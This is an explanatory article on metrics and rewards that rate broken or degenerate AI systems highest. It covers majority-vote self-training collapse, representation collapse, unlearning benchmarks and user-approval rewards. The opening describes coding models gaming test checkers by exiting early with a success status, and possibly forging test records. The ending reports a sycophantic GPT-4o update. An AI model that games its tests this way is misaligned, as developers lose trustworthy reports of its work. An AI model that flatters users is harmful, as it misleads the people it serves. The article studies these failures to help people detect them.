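Some language models that write software have used a related exploit. Developers often train these models by running tests on their code and rewarding them if the tests pass. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) summarises 2025 findings that trained models sometimes ended programs early to get a passing score without a correct solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists exiting early with a success status as a known form of reward hacking.

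When a program finishes, it returns a number to the system that started it, and zero normally means success. If the model's code makes the test program exit with a zero before any test has run, a checker that reads only that number records a pass. In this case the model ends the program that was supposed to test it, rather than its own episode. A stopped program can't report a failed test, much as a patient who dies at home can't raise a hospital's readmission rate. A checker could instead require a recorded pass for every test, which a stopped program can't provide, although a model with access to the records might still forge them.

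## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

When developers have no tests or answer key to check a language model's work against, they can ask the model the same question many times and reward the answers that match its most common one. This reward measures how consistently the model agrees with itself. It fails the dead-man test because a broken model that answers 0 to every question always agrees with itself and so earns the highest possible reward.

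### Training without an answer key

Reinforcement learning has improved language models most clearly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to go beyond these areas, points out that many useful tasks have no single right answer to check. Human judges become more expensive as models' reasoning gets longer, and on the hardest problems even experts may need a model's help to find mistakes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) adds that models that surpass people will have to train on problems whose answers nobody knows.

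Majority-vote training needs only the questions. The version that Shafayat and colleagues use repeats four steps:

1. The model answers each question in a batch many times, usually 16 questions with 32 attempts each. Chance plays a part in how a model writes, so the answers differ.
2. The training program takes the most common final answer to each question as that question's label.
3. It gives a reward of 1 to every attempt whose final answer matches the label and 0 to the rest.
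4. It updates the model so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The updated model then answers the next batch, so the labels come from the same model rewarded for matching them. Because the method needs no answer key, developers can even apply it to the test problems a model will be judged on. Zuo and colleagues introduced a version of this method in 2025 called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL).

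The method relies on the most common answer across many attempts being right more often than the answer from a single attempt. This is often true in mathematics, where correct solutions all reach the same number and mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

### How the leading answer takes over

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse a simpler reward that makes the arithmetic easy. Each answer's reward is the probability that another attempt at the same question would produce it, which is just the answer's own probability. If answer i has probability pᵢ, the mean reward is

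S = Σ pᵢ².

Training depends on each answer's advantage, pᵢ − S, which is its reward minus the mean reward. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean reward S is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the advantages are +0.12, −0.08 and −0.18. Training therefore makes the first answer more likely and the other two less likely.

Nothing in this calculation depends on which answer is right. The mean reward is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the leading answer gains unless it is tied. In one standard form of the update, each step multiplies an answer's probability by e raised to its advantage, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The table follows the example for ten such steps, supposing that the second answer is the correct one:

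| Updates | Leading answer (wrong) | Second answer (correct) | Third answer (wrong) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 55.9% | 27.5% | 16.6% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 63.7% | 23.5% | 12.7% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 91.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.00 |

The reward rises at every step while the model gets worse at answering the question. Once every attempt gives the same answer, each attempt receives the mean reward, so all the advantages are zero. The reward for that question then no longer updates the model, even if the answer is wrong.

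The majority-vote reward pushes in the same direction more bluntly, because it gives the leading answer 1 and every other answer nothing.

### One answer per question, or one answer for everything

The example looks bad because the leading answer was wrong. Suppose instead that a model has the same three probabilities on each of 100 questions, and that the correct answer leads on 60 of them and comes second on the other 40. A single attempt is then right 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42% of the time. If the model always gives the leading answer, it is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy rises because it no longer gives answers it already rated less likely, even though it hasn't learned to solve anything new.

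A model that answers 0 to all 100 questions agrees with itself just as well:

| | Before training | Commits to each question's leading answer | Answers 0 to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 42% | 60% | Near zero |

The last two models earn the same reward, so whether training helps depends on which of them it produces. Shafayat and colleagues argue that a large and varied set of questions makes a model more likely to learn the constant answer. The model uses the same parameters for every question, and new questions keep arriving. Learning to solve them all is harder than learning to end every response with the same number, which earns the reward immediately, even on questions the model has never seen.

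Their experiment on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, fits this explanation. When they trained the model on only the exam's 30 problems, it settled on a single answer to nearly every one, but its accuracy stayed high. With so few problems, it could reach full agreement by memorising the answer it gave most often to each, and the reward then stopped changing it.

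### Early gains and then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter math model from Alibaba. They compared majority-vote training with training on correct answers, and tested the resulting models on contest problems that were not in the training sets. With majority voting, peak accuracy was about double the original model's on all three training sets, and about the same as with correct answers on two of them.

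On the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, majority voting reached about 75% of the accuracy of training on correct answers. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, then collapsed just as the reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with a few meaningless words or symbols and the final answer 1. A second model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and the first model collapsed on one of the easier sets when it trained on that set for more than two passes.

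In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how often the majority's answer was correct during training, and found that this accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. With Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the majority-vote reward quickly reached its highest level, while the reward from correct answers rose gradually.

In one of their examples, the problem is to find m + n, where m/n is the value of a nested fraction in lowest terms. The model trained by majority vote correctly simplifies the fraction to 109/33 and adds 109 and 33 to get 142, but then gives 0 as its final answer.

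*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing happening with science questions. Qwen2.5-3B, trained by majority vote, improved temporarily, then collapsed after about 500 updates. By update 846, according to the paper, it gave 0 as its final answer to every question. The paper prints two of these responses. In one, the model correctly calculates how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, 68.4 grams, but answers 0. In the other, it derives the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answers 0. Both responses earned a reward of 1.0 because every attempt at the question gave the same answer.

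In these last examples the models could still do the work. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not favor keeping the reasoning or removing it. Qwen2.5-3B kept its reasoning, while the model in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment lost it.

The shared answer can also be a letter. Hwang and Hwang trained another small Qwen model to answer 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter from ten options. It mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

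Some models resist collapse for longer. Among the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only a version of Qwen built for mathematics kept improving under majority voting. A small Llama model did improve once they had first trained it on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning, and it improved more if they trained it on 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text before that. Training on solutions without the reasoning didn't help. Better preparation probably makes the early labels more accurate, so the model can earn reward by solving the problems. It may only delay the collapse, though. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also built for mathematics, and it improved for hundreds of updates before it began to answer 1 to everything.

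### Why wrong labels can still teach

The early gains are often large. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 7,500 problems from MATH, a standard collection of contest questions. Training with majority-vote labels raised its accuracy on the 500 test problems in MATH-500 from 72.4% to 79.8%, compared with 82.6% when it was trained with correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, its accuracy rose from 27.8% to 89.8%, slightly above the 87.3% it reached with correct answers. The model probably made such a large gain on easy problems by learning to present answers in the expected form as well as learning mathematics. Qwen models also sometimes improve when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness, so the majority-vote labels may not account for all of the improvement.

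Committing to each question's leading answer can't explain all of the gains. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites Zuo and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose majority-answer accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even the model's single answers were right more often than its original majority answers. Neither result would have been possible if the model had only learned to give its original majority answer to each question.

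Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions together. Each question contributes a proposed change to the model's parameters, and the training program applies the sum of these proposals. When they measured this with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own proposal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

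Suppose 100 proposals each have length 1. If they all point the same way, their sum has length 100, but if they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and the sum has length about 10. Wilson and colleagues found that proposals based on correct answers slightly share a direction, while the errors that majority voting introduces do not. With enough questions in a batch, the correct part of the signal therefore outgrows the errors.

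They checked this on five models from the Qwen and Llama families by scoring the same responses once with majority labels and once with correct answers. They then measured the cosine of the angle between the two combined changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After correcting for the limited number of questions, they found a cosine of 1, within the margin of error, for every model.

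In a further test on one of the models, the researchers deliberately corrupted the correct labels. Flipping about 20% of the rewards at random left the direction of the change the same, with a cosine of about 1. Flipping the same share according to response length, so that the errors followed a rule, reduced the cosine to 0.29. When about 31% were flipped by length, the change pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Whether the errors follow a pattern therefore matters more than how many there are.

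This also suggests why collapse is so damaging. A model that habitually answers 0 makes the same error across questions, so the proposals that reinforce the habit add up instead of cancelling. Wilson and colleagues report results from training runs of only 20 updates, whereas Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse after hundreds. Wilson and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with the collapses, since it describes the early period when majority voting works.

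Even in that period, correct answers did better. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with each kind of label, and tested it on MATH-500:

| | Gain with majority labels | Gain with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of the majority of 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Training on majority votes produced about 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy that training on correct answers did, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-answer accuracy. Most of what the model learned was to give its most common answer more often, though some of those answers also improved. Of 66 hard test problems on which the majority was wrong at the start, 13 had a correct majority after 20 updates, about three times as many as chance alone would produce. On the training questions, the gap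 between the model's reward and its true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 points, while it stayed at 9 to 10 points in the run with correct answers.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

One way to prevent collapse is to add a term to the reward or the training objective that keeps the answers varied. Hwang and Hwang call any such term exploration, and they calculate how strong it has to be. In their simplest case, a question has n possible answers and a term of strength c pulls every answer's probability towards 1/n. Suppose one answer leads with probability M and the others share the rest equally. The agreement reward pushes M up, the exploration term pulls it down, and the two balance when

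c = (n ÷ (n − 1)) × M × (1 − M).

With ten possible answers, one answer takes over from almost any starting point if c is below 0.1, because the pull is too weak to prevent this even when all the answers are nearly equal. If c is above about 0.28, no answer can keep a lead, since M × (1 − M) is never more than 0.25. The model then ends up guessing uniformly, so exploration that is too strong also destroys knowledge.

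Between those values, the outcome depends on the leading answer's starting probability. At c = 0.2, the formula balances at M = 24% and at M = 76%. A leading answer that starts above 24% rises to 76%, while one that starts below 24% falls back to 10%. Collapse is therefore easiest to prevent early in training, before any answer has a large lead. Once an answer has half the probability, only a c above 0.28 can bring it back down.

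Exploration of this kind treats all answers alike, so it can't change their order. In the earlier example, where a wrong answer had 50% and the correct one 30%, exploration can keep the correct answer from disappearing but can't make it the most likely. Hwang and Hwang prove this for a single question in isolation. In a real model, training on other questions can overturn a wrong majority, as it did for the 13 problems in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

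Another form of exploration adds a bonus for rare answers, equal to b × ln(1/p), where p is the answer's share of the attempts. If seven of eight attempts agree, each of the seven receives 1 + b × ln(8/7), and the odd one out receives b × ln 8. The odd one out does better only if b × ln 7 is more than 1, which requires b to be above about 0.51. Below that, the majority answer still gains and the last alternative disappears.

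The threshold also depends on where developers add the bonus. Many training programs divide each group's advantages by how much the rewards in the group vary. A bonus added after that division needs to be roughly two to three times as strong as one added before it.

Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the attempts that produced an answer gave the same one. After 200 updates without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the eligible problems had collapsed. With a bonus of 0.6 applied before the division, at most 2% had collapsed. With the same bonus applied after the division, 62% to 77% had collapsed, about the same as with no bonus.

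Preventing collapse had a cost in accuracy:

| | Untrained | No bonus | Bonus of 0.6 before the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is correct | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers is correct | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Another model picks the best of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept far more correct answers among the attempts, but it eliminated more than nine-tenths of the gain in single-answer accuracy. The gain without a bonus is close to what the model would get just by committing to its starting majority answers, since half of those were right and the model ended at 48%. The result might be less discouraging on ordinary problems, where majority answers are right more often.

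Keeping correct answers among a model's attempts is useful only if something can pick them out. Hwang and Hwang used a second model, trained to judge reasoning, to pick the best of 32 attempts. The judge did better with attempts from the model trained with the bonus than from the one trained without it, but it did best with attempts from the untrained model. So with a good judge, neither kind of training helped on these problems.

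### Taking the labels from somewhere else

Exploration leaves the model generating its own labels, but several other repairs change where the labels come from. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question, stored the results and trained against those fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy. A model that answered 0 to everything would then be rewarded only on questions whose stored label was 0.

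However, fixed labels can't improve as the model does. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them produced far less of the improvement that correct answers would. This is probably because the original model's mistakes stay the same throughout training.

One of the two compromises tested in Zhang and colleagues' *Co-rewarding* has another model rephrase each question, then uses the majority answer to each version as the label for the other. Training remained stable on the MATH problems but collapsed on a version of DAPO. A model that gives the same answer to every question still matches both labels, so rephrasing makes the exploit harder to reach but doesn't remove it.

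The other compromise takes labels from a slowly changing copy of the model. After each update, the copy moves towards the current model, by 1% of the distance at the start of training and 0.01% by the end. If the model suddenly develops a habit of answering 0, it gets little reward, because the copy doesn't have that habit yet. This version stayed stable on every training set, and its labels became more accurate over time. With enough further training, though, the copy would acquire the habit too.

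*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) warns that majority voting would reward a model for answering 0 to every mathematics problem. The paper bases its reward on the reasoning instead. It measures whether each step of a solution makes that solution's answer more likely than the other answers the model has given, since correct solutions tend to favour their own answer early. But if every attempt ends in 0, there are no other answers to compare it with, and the formula counts every step as consistent. The paper therefore adds a separate reward for less predictable steps, which is meant to keep the answers varied.

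Training on easier questions also helps prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO on which the model's answers were already most consistent. The reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little to gain from a constant answer, and the model didn't collapse in three passes through the data. Its accuracy came close to that of a model trained with correct answers on the full set. But this approach leaves out the hard problems, where developers most want a method that needs no answer key.

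The simplest fix uses a few correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, fewer than 200 problems, and checked the model's accuracy on them during training. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same time as accuracy on the separate contest problems, so stopping training at that peak preserved most of the gain.

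## Losses and tests that rate broken neural networks highest

Majority-vote training can reward a model for answering 0 to every question, so that its output no longer depends on its input. Developers train a network to minimise a number called the loss, often choose among several trained networks, and then test the one they chose. At each of these stages, a common score can rank a network with the same fault first.

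### Identical outputs for every image

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. In one common version, the training program makes two altered copies of each photograph, called views, for example by cropping it in two places and changing the colours. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, called its representation, and training makes the two representations more similar. Crops of a dog's head and back should get similar numbers because both show the same dog. Developers then use the representations for tasks such as recognising objects.

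If f(v) is the representation of view v, the simplest loss is the squared difference

loss = ‖f(v₁) − f(v₂)‖²,

averaged over many images. If the network maps every image to the same constant vector c, the loss is ‖c − c‖² = 0, the lowest possible value, although nothing in the representations now distinguishes a dog from a lorry. Researchers call this representation collapse.

Training on this loss leads to collapse. Suppose a tiny network multiplies a one-number image by a weight w, and the two views of an image are 1.1 and 0.9. The loss is (1.1w − 0.9w)² = 0.04w². Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers this loss by shrinking w. With a step size of 1, w shrinks by 8% at each step, so after 50 steps it is about 1.5% of its starting value. As the loss falls, the network becomes less able to tell images apart.

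One repair is to penalise outputs that don't vary between images, as Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun did in their 2021 method, VICReg. Each number in the representation adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − s), where s is roughly its standard deviation across a batch of images. In a constant network, s is about zero, so each penalty is about 1. If the images in the example have a standard deviation of 1, s equals w, and the total loss is 1 at w = 0 and 0.04 at w = 1, where training settles.

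With the variance term alone, a network could still output the same varying number a hundred times, so VICReg also penalises correlations between the numbers. Neither term measures whether the variation is useful. A network could satisfy both terms with simple colour statistics, which is one reason to alter the colours between views.

Another repair treats the two views differently. In SimSiam, which Xinlei Chen and Kaiming He introduced in 2020, a small extra network predicts one view's representation from the other's. Each update treats the representation being predicted as a fixed target, so training moves only the prediction. The views then swap roles.

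When Chen and He removed the fixed target, the loss quickly reached its best possible value. A classifier using the resulting representations was right 0.1% of the time on a test with 1,000 categories, the same as guessing. With the fixed target, it was right 67.7% of the time. Removing the extra network also reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

A constant network would get the best possible loss in SimSiam, so the loss fails the dead-man test even with this repair. The asymmetry only makes training unlikely to produce one, and researchers don't fully understand why it works. Developers who rely on it need to track both the loss and how much the representations vary.

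Both approaches remain in use. DINOv3, an image model that Meta released in 2025, trains a student network to match a teacher whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's own, and adds a loss term that pushes representations apart. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published later that year, has no teacher or fixed target. Instead, its loss penalises representations that depart from an even, bell-shaped spread, and a constant output departs from it about as far as possible.

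### Selecting networks with almost no working units

Developers often train many versions of a network with different settings and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data held back from training. This can lead to a poor choice if the network will later be used on different data. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers could choose better by using measurements of the network itself. They trained pools of 48 networks on biological problems, such as predicting how well a protein variant works.

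Their proxy rests on the idea that a network generalises better if small changes to its weights barely affect the loss. Researchers call such solutions flat. Suppose a prediction is w × a, where a is the output of one of the network's units and w is the weight on it. A small change to w changes the prediction by that amount times a, so small outputs make the loss flatter. The proxy is therefore the average squared output of the network's units:

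P = (1/L) × Σ (mean squared output of the units in layer ℓ),

where L is the number of hidden layers. Nagarsekar and colleagues calculated P on batches of 64 training examples and used the highest value. A lower P is supposed to mean a better network.

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit is dead if it outputs zero for every example. If all the units are dead, P is zero, which is the best possible score, but the network predicts the same value for every input. Training then sets that value close to the average of the training data.

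The proxy picked such networks on one protein dataset but not on another:

| | Amylase | Hydrophobic Core |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with constant predictions | 24% | 0% |
| Networks with more than half their units dead | 77% | 30% |
| Dead units in the proxy's typical pick | 99.8% | 52.5% |
| Squared error of the network that validation picked | 2.54 | about 23 |
| Squared error of always predicting the training average | 1.145 | 29.8 |

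On Amylase, a set of 3,706 enzyme variants, the proxy picked broken networks, whose median error of 1.145 was the same as always predicting the training average. These networks still beat the validation picks in all 20 repetitions. Nagarsekar and colleagues had planned four main comparisons of the proxy with validation in advance, and only this one showed a statistically significant difference.

The dead networks had lower error because the working ones had learned little that applied to the test. The benchmark separates training and test variants by the position of their mutations, and the rank correlation between the validation picks' predictions and the true values was only about 0.01. When predictions are unrelated to the true values,

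mean squared error = variance of the true values + variance of the predictions + (difference between their averages)².

A constant prediction has no variance, so it has a lower error than predictions with the same average whose variation is unrelated to the true values. But biologists want to know which variants to try, and a constant prediction ranks none of them above the others. In 14 of the 20 repetitions, the network that the proxy rated highest gave exactly the same prediction for every test variant.

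In the Hydrophobic Core dataset, every test variant works better than every training variant. The training average is therefore far below every correct test answer, which makes the last term of the formula large. The pool also contained no constant networks, so the proxy could not select one.

Nagarsekar and colleagues conclude that whether such a signal rewards collapse depends on the dataset. That is true of the test error but not of the proxy, which would give a completely dead network a perfect score on any dataset. With Hydrophobic Core, the test error would at least have exposed the mistake.

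Even with constant networks removed from the Amylase pool, the proxy picked networks with a median of 96% dead units and almost constant predictions. Removing every network with more than half its units dead cut the proxy's advantage from 1.39 to a statistically insignificant 0.36, although the researchers chose the cutoff of half after seeing the original result. Ranking networks on validation error and the proxy together also avoided constant networks on Amylase, since these did badly on validation. But on Hydrophobic Core, the combination increased the error by 0.73 compared with validation alone.

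Collapse this severe may be uncommon elsewhere. The networks had no normalisation layers, which rescale signals between layers and make dead units less common. None of the study's other seven test conditions produced a network with constant output.

### When a model forgets how to write

Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training data, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their records. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the result should be nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without that data. Retraining a large model after every request is too expensive, and many tests therefore check only whether the model still gives the answers it was supposed to forget.

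Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that such tests can go badly wrong. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, whom a model can know about only if researchers train it on them. They tried to remove what a small Llama model had learned about some of these authors by using gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the recorded answers less likely.

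Reverse training lowers the logarithm of an answer's probability, which has no lower limit. The logarithm falls by 4.6 when the probability drops from 100% to 1%, and by another 4.6 when it drops from 1% to 0.01%. The method therefore keeps changing the model long after the answer has practically disappeared.

When Li and colleagues asked the resulting model what an invented author's parents did for a living, it repeated the word "always" over and over. It scored 0.00, the best possible result, on all three of the benchmark's measures of forgetting: the probability of the original answer, the overlap in wording, and the model's preference for the true answer over false ones. A model that can't write a sentence will always do well on measures like these, because it can't reveal anything.

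A gentler method, negative preference optimisation, left the model able to write but didn't remove the information. The original model had answered that another invented author typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, it answered that she mainly writes in English. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the overlap in wording from 1.00 to 0.20, although the model still gave the same fact. Li and colleagues call this spurious unlearning.

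Training a model to make a recorded sentence less likely can make a rephrasing of it more likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 100%. Suppose the recorded sentence has a probability of 90%, a rephrasing has 6% and all other answers share 4%. If training cuts the recorded sentence to 5% and the other probabilities keep their proportions, the rephrasing rises to 57%.

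Li and colleagues' repair also suppresses the answers to which the model itself gives high probability. When they made the small Llama model forget 10% of the authors, the better of their two versions scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, compared with 0.58 for the gentler method and 0.64 for a retrained model. They also had another language model rate how natural the answers were, which would detect the model that repeats "always".

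The lowest forgetting score is the wrong target because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, a retrained model may still give partly correct answers. A model that had really forgotten an author could still guess that the author writes in English, just as a person who had never heard of the author could.

### Do usefulness scores catch the damage?

Defenders of these tests can reply that benchmarks also measure whether a model remains useful. According to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), TOFU's utility score is the harmonic mean of nine results, which cover the authors the model should remember, real authors and facts about the world. A harmonic mean is low if any one result is low. For example, eight results of 0.7 and one of 0.01 have a harmonic mean of 0.08. A model that answered "always" to everything would therefore get a utility score close to zero.

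This defence works against total collapse, but it depends on how evaluators combine the scores. Suppose a collapsed model scores 1 for forgetting and 0 for utility. Before any unlearning, Li and colleagues' small model scored 0.09 for forgetting and 0.71 for utility. An ordinary average would rank the collapsed model higher, 0.50 to 0.40. The harmonic mean, which Li and colleagues use, gives the collapsed model 0 and the original model 0.16.

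Usefulness tests that don't require writing offer less protection. MMLU, a common choice, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A testing program can check which answer letter the model gives the highest probability, so a model could pass without being able to write a coherent paragraph. Aggressive unlearning often makes a model's output repetitive, so *Learning What to Forget* (2026) measures repetitiveness alongside MMLU. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) does the same, and also has a judge model compare each response with the original model's.

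The damage may also be confined to the deleted topic. A model that repeats one word when asked about a deleted author, but writes well about everything else, could keep a high utility score unless evaluators check the fluency of its replies about that author.

In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) tested how well a usefulness score separates working models from broken ones. They made 234 unlearned versions of models that answer questions about images, and compared them with models trained only on the data to be kept. They classed a model as collapsed if it answered fewer than 70% of the retained questions correctly, and 64 models met this definition.

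The researchers measured each model's distance from the retrained model by adding up the differences in accuracy on forgotten and retained questions. Among the 170 healthy models, those with lower accuracy on forgotten questions tended to be closer to the retrained model, with a correlation of 0.47. Among the collapsed models, they tended to be farther away, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.99. Part of this pattern is built in, because the distance includes accuracy on the forgotten questions, but low accuracy on those questions still has opposite meanings in the two groups.

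The retrained models answered 77% to 85% of the forgotten questions correctly without having trained on them, since much of the information was available elsewhere. Pushing a model's accuracy far below that range moves it further from the retrained model. Training on wrong answers gave the lowest accuracy on forgotten questions of any method at every training strength. At the highest strength, it also produced the model furthest from the retrained one.

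Evaluators can therefore catch this kind of collapse by using a usefulness score to exclude broken models before comparing the rest. The 70% cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but the correlation among healthy models stayed positive when Khan and colleagues moved it anywhere between 60% and 80%.

Passing that test doesn't prove that a model has forgotten. Unlearning moved the accuracies of 78% of the healthy models closer to the retrained model's, but in 94% the internal activations moved further away. In a separate experiment, the researchers reordered the options in science questions that unlearned models had answered wrongly. The models then answered 25% of these questions correctly in every new order, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On another set of questions the figures were 9% and 7%, so hidden knowledge doesn't always remain.

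### Checks that come before the scores

A model that never learned the data can appear to have forgotten it, just as a broken model can, because neither reproduces it. In validity-gated evaluation, Khan and colleagues require an experiment to pass three checks before anyone interprets its scores.

The data check requires the original model to answer at least 15 percentage points more of the questions to be forgotten correctly than the retrained model, while their scores on the questions to be retained may differ by at most 3 points. MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented personal profiles, failed because the original model answered only 18.9% correctly and the retrained model 6.2%. The check also requires that no question appear in both sets. MMBench, an image benchmark, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 distinct questions. If researchers split the rows at random, about half of the questions to be forgotten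 also appear among those to be retained.

The scoring check compares correct answers with deliberately wrong ones. Khan and colleagues examined a lenient scorer that accepted an answer if the correct letter appeared anywhere in it. When they left the options out of the prompt, an untrained model scored 87% when graded against the correct letters and 84% against wrong ones, so such a scorer can't show whether a model has forgotten anything.

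The code check verifies that training does what the researchers intended. In their test, correct code improved accuracy by 31 points more on the questions to be forgotten than on other questions. Training for only one pass through the data reduced this difference to 2 points, and counting the wrong words towards the loss reduced it to −4. Both faulty runs finished without an error message.

None of these checks would catch the model that repeats "always", because they examine the experiment rather than the unlearned model. Evaluators also need to require a minimum score on retained questions.

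### A tutor that stops adapting

A fault of this kind can be harder to spot when the model still writes fluent text and varies most of its decisions. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) built an index of how well an AI tutor adapts to a learner. The tutor reads a short description of the learner and plans five activities. For each activity, it makes five decisions, such as how much support to give, and each decision has four options. The index averages ratings, from −1 to +1, of how well each of the 25 choices suits the learner.

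The index assumes that the learner stays the same throughout the plan. If s(a) is the score of activity a, the plan's score is

(s(a₁) + s(a₂) + s(a₃) + s(a₄) + s(a₅)) ÷ 5,

which is highest when all five activities use the best-scoring options. A perfect plan can therefore repeat the same choices five times, as if the pupil had learned nothing from the first four activities.

The researchers trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 589 such plans and tested it on 200 learners who weren't in the training data. Its average index was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the untrained version, and every plan it produced repeated the same choices across all five activities. For the type of thinking an activity should require, it chose repeated practice for all 200 learners, while the untrained version had used all four options.

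The score for the decision in which everyone got the same option fell from 0.24 to 0.04, so the index did not reward that uniformity itself. A random choice would earn 0.135 on average across the full set of cases. The overall index still rose because it is the average of five decision scores, and the other four must have risen by an average of 0.20 each. Unlike a constant network's training loss, this metric did record the harm, but only in one of its component scores.

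The learner descriptions may be part of the problem. The best type of thinking depends on how far a learner has progressed, but neither the models nor a simple text classifier could reliably infer that progress from the descriptions. However, the untrained version did better on the same descriptions.

The researchers also asked 31 trained educators to rate plans for 30 of the learners used in training. The original plans came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the later ones from the trained Qwen model. The average index rose from 0.05 to 0.42, while the educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

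Repetition may not explain all of the fall in ratings. The trained model had also copied 748 of its 750 explanations word for word from a bank of 100 stock phrases, so they no longer referred to the learner. No educator rated the untrained Qwen model's plans, although they had about the same index and variety as Gemini's. But the trained model's plans received an average rating of 2.2 where educators complained about repetition, compared with 3.2 for its other plans.

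Correcting only one decision in each training example kept the plans varied, but improved the index by at most about a third as much. When the researchers rescored the plans as if the learner progressed from one activity to the next, the trained model's advantage over the original plans fell from 0.37 to 0.07.

One proposed test measures adaptation directly by giving the tutor pairs of learners who differ in one respect and scoring how its decisions change. A tutor that gave everyone the same option would show no adaptation.

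## Chat assistants scored by the users they may harm

The outside educators who rated the AI tutor's plans noticed a decline while the index rose. Companies that run chat assistants instead rely heavily on users' own judgments. User approval influences how companies train an assistant and whether they release a new version, but it can rise when the assistant confirms a false belief or makes someone dependent. Harmed users still score the assistant, whereas the people who died in the hospital and poverty examples could affect the figures only by their absence.

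### How approval becomes a reward

After training a language model on a very large amount of text, developers adjust it to be a useful assistant. According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a common method uses a preference model, a second network that learns to predict which replies people will prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward. Companies can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that these ratings are free, unlike those of paid raters, and that satisfying users suits a company's commercial interests.

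Companies also use approval to decide whether to release a new version. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. If return visits count in its favour, the new version scores best when users can't get through the day without the assistant.

Suppose 70% of well-served users give a thumbs-up, and 80% of users whose false beliefs the assistant has confirmed do so. If h of n users are in the second group, the approval rate is

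M(h) = 70% + 10% × (h/n),

which rises with every user the assistant misleads. A dead user can't press a button or come back, so approval passes the dead-man test if people ask only about death. It fails if they ask about a user who has become convinced of something false.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much.

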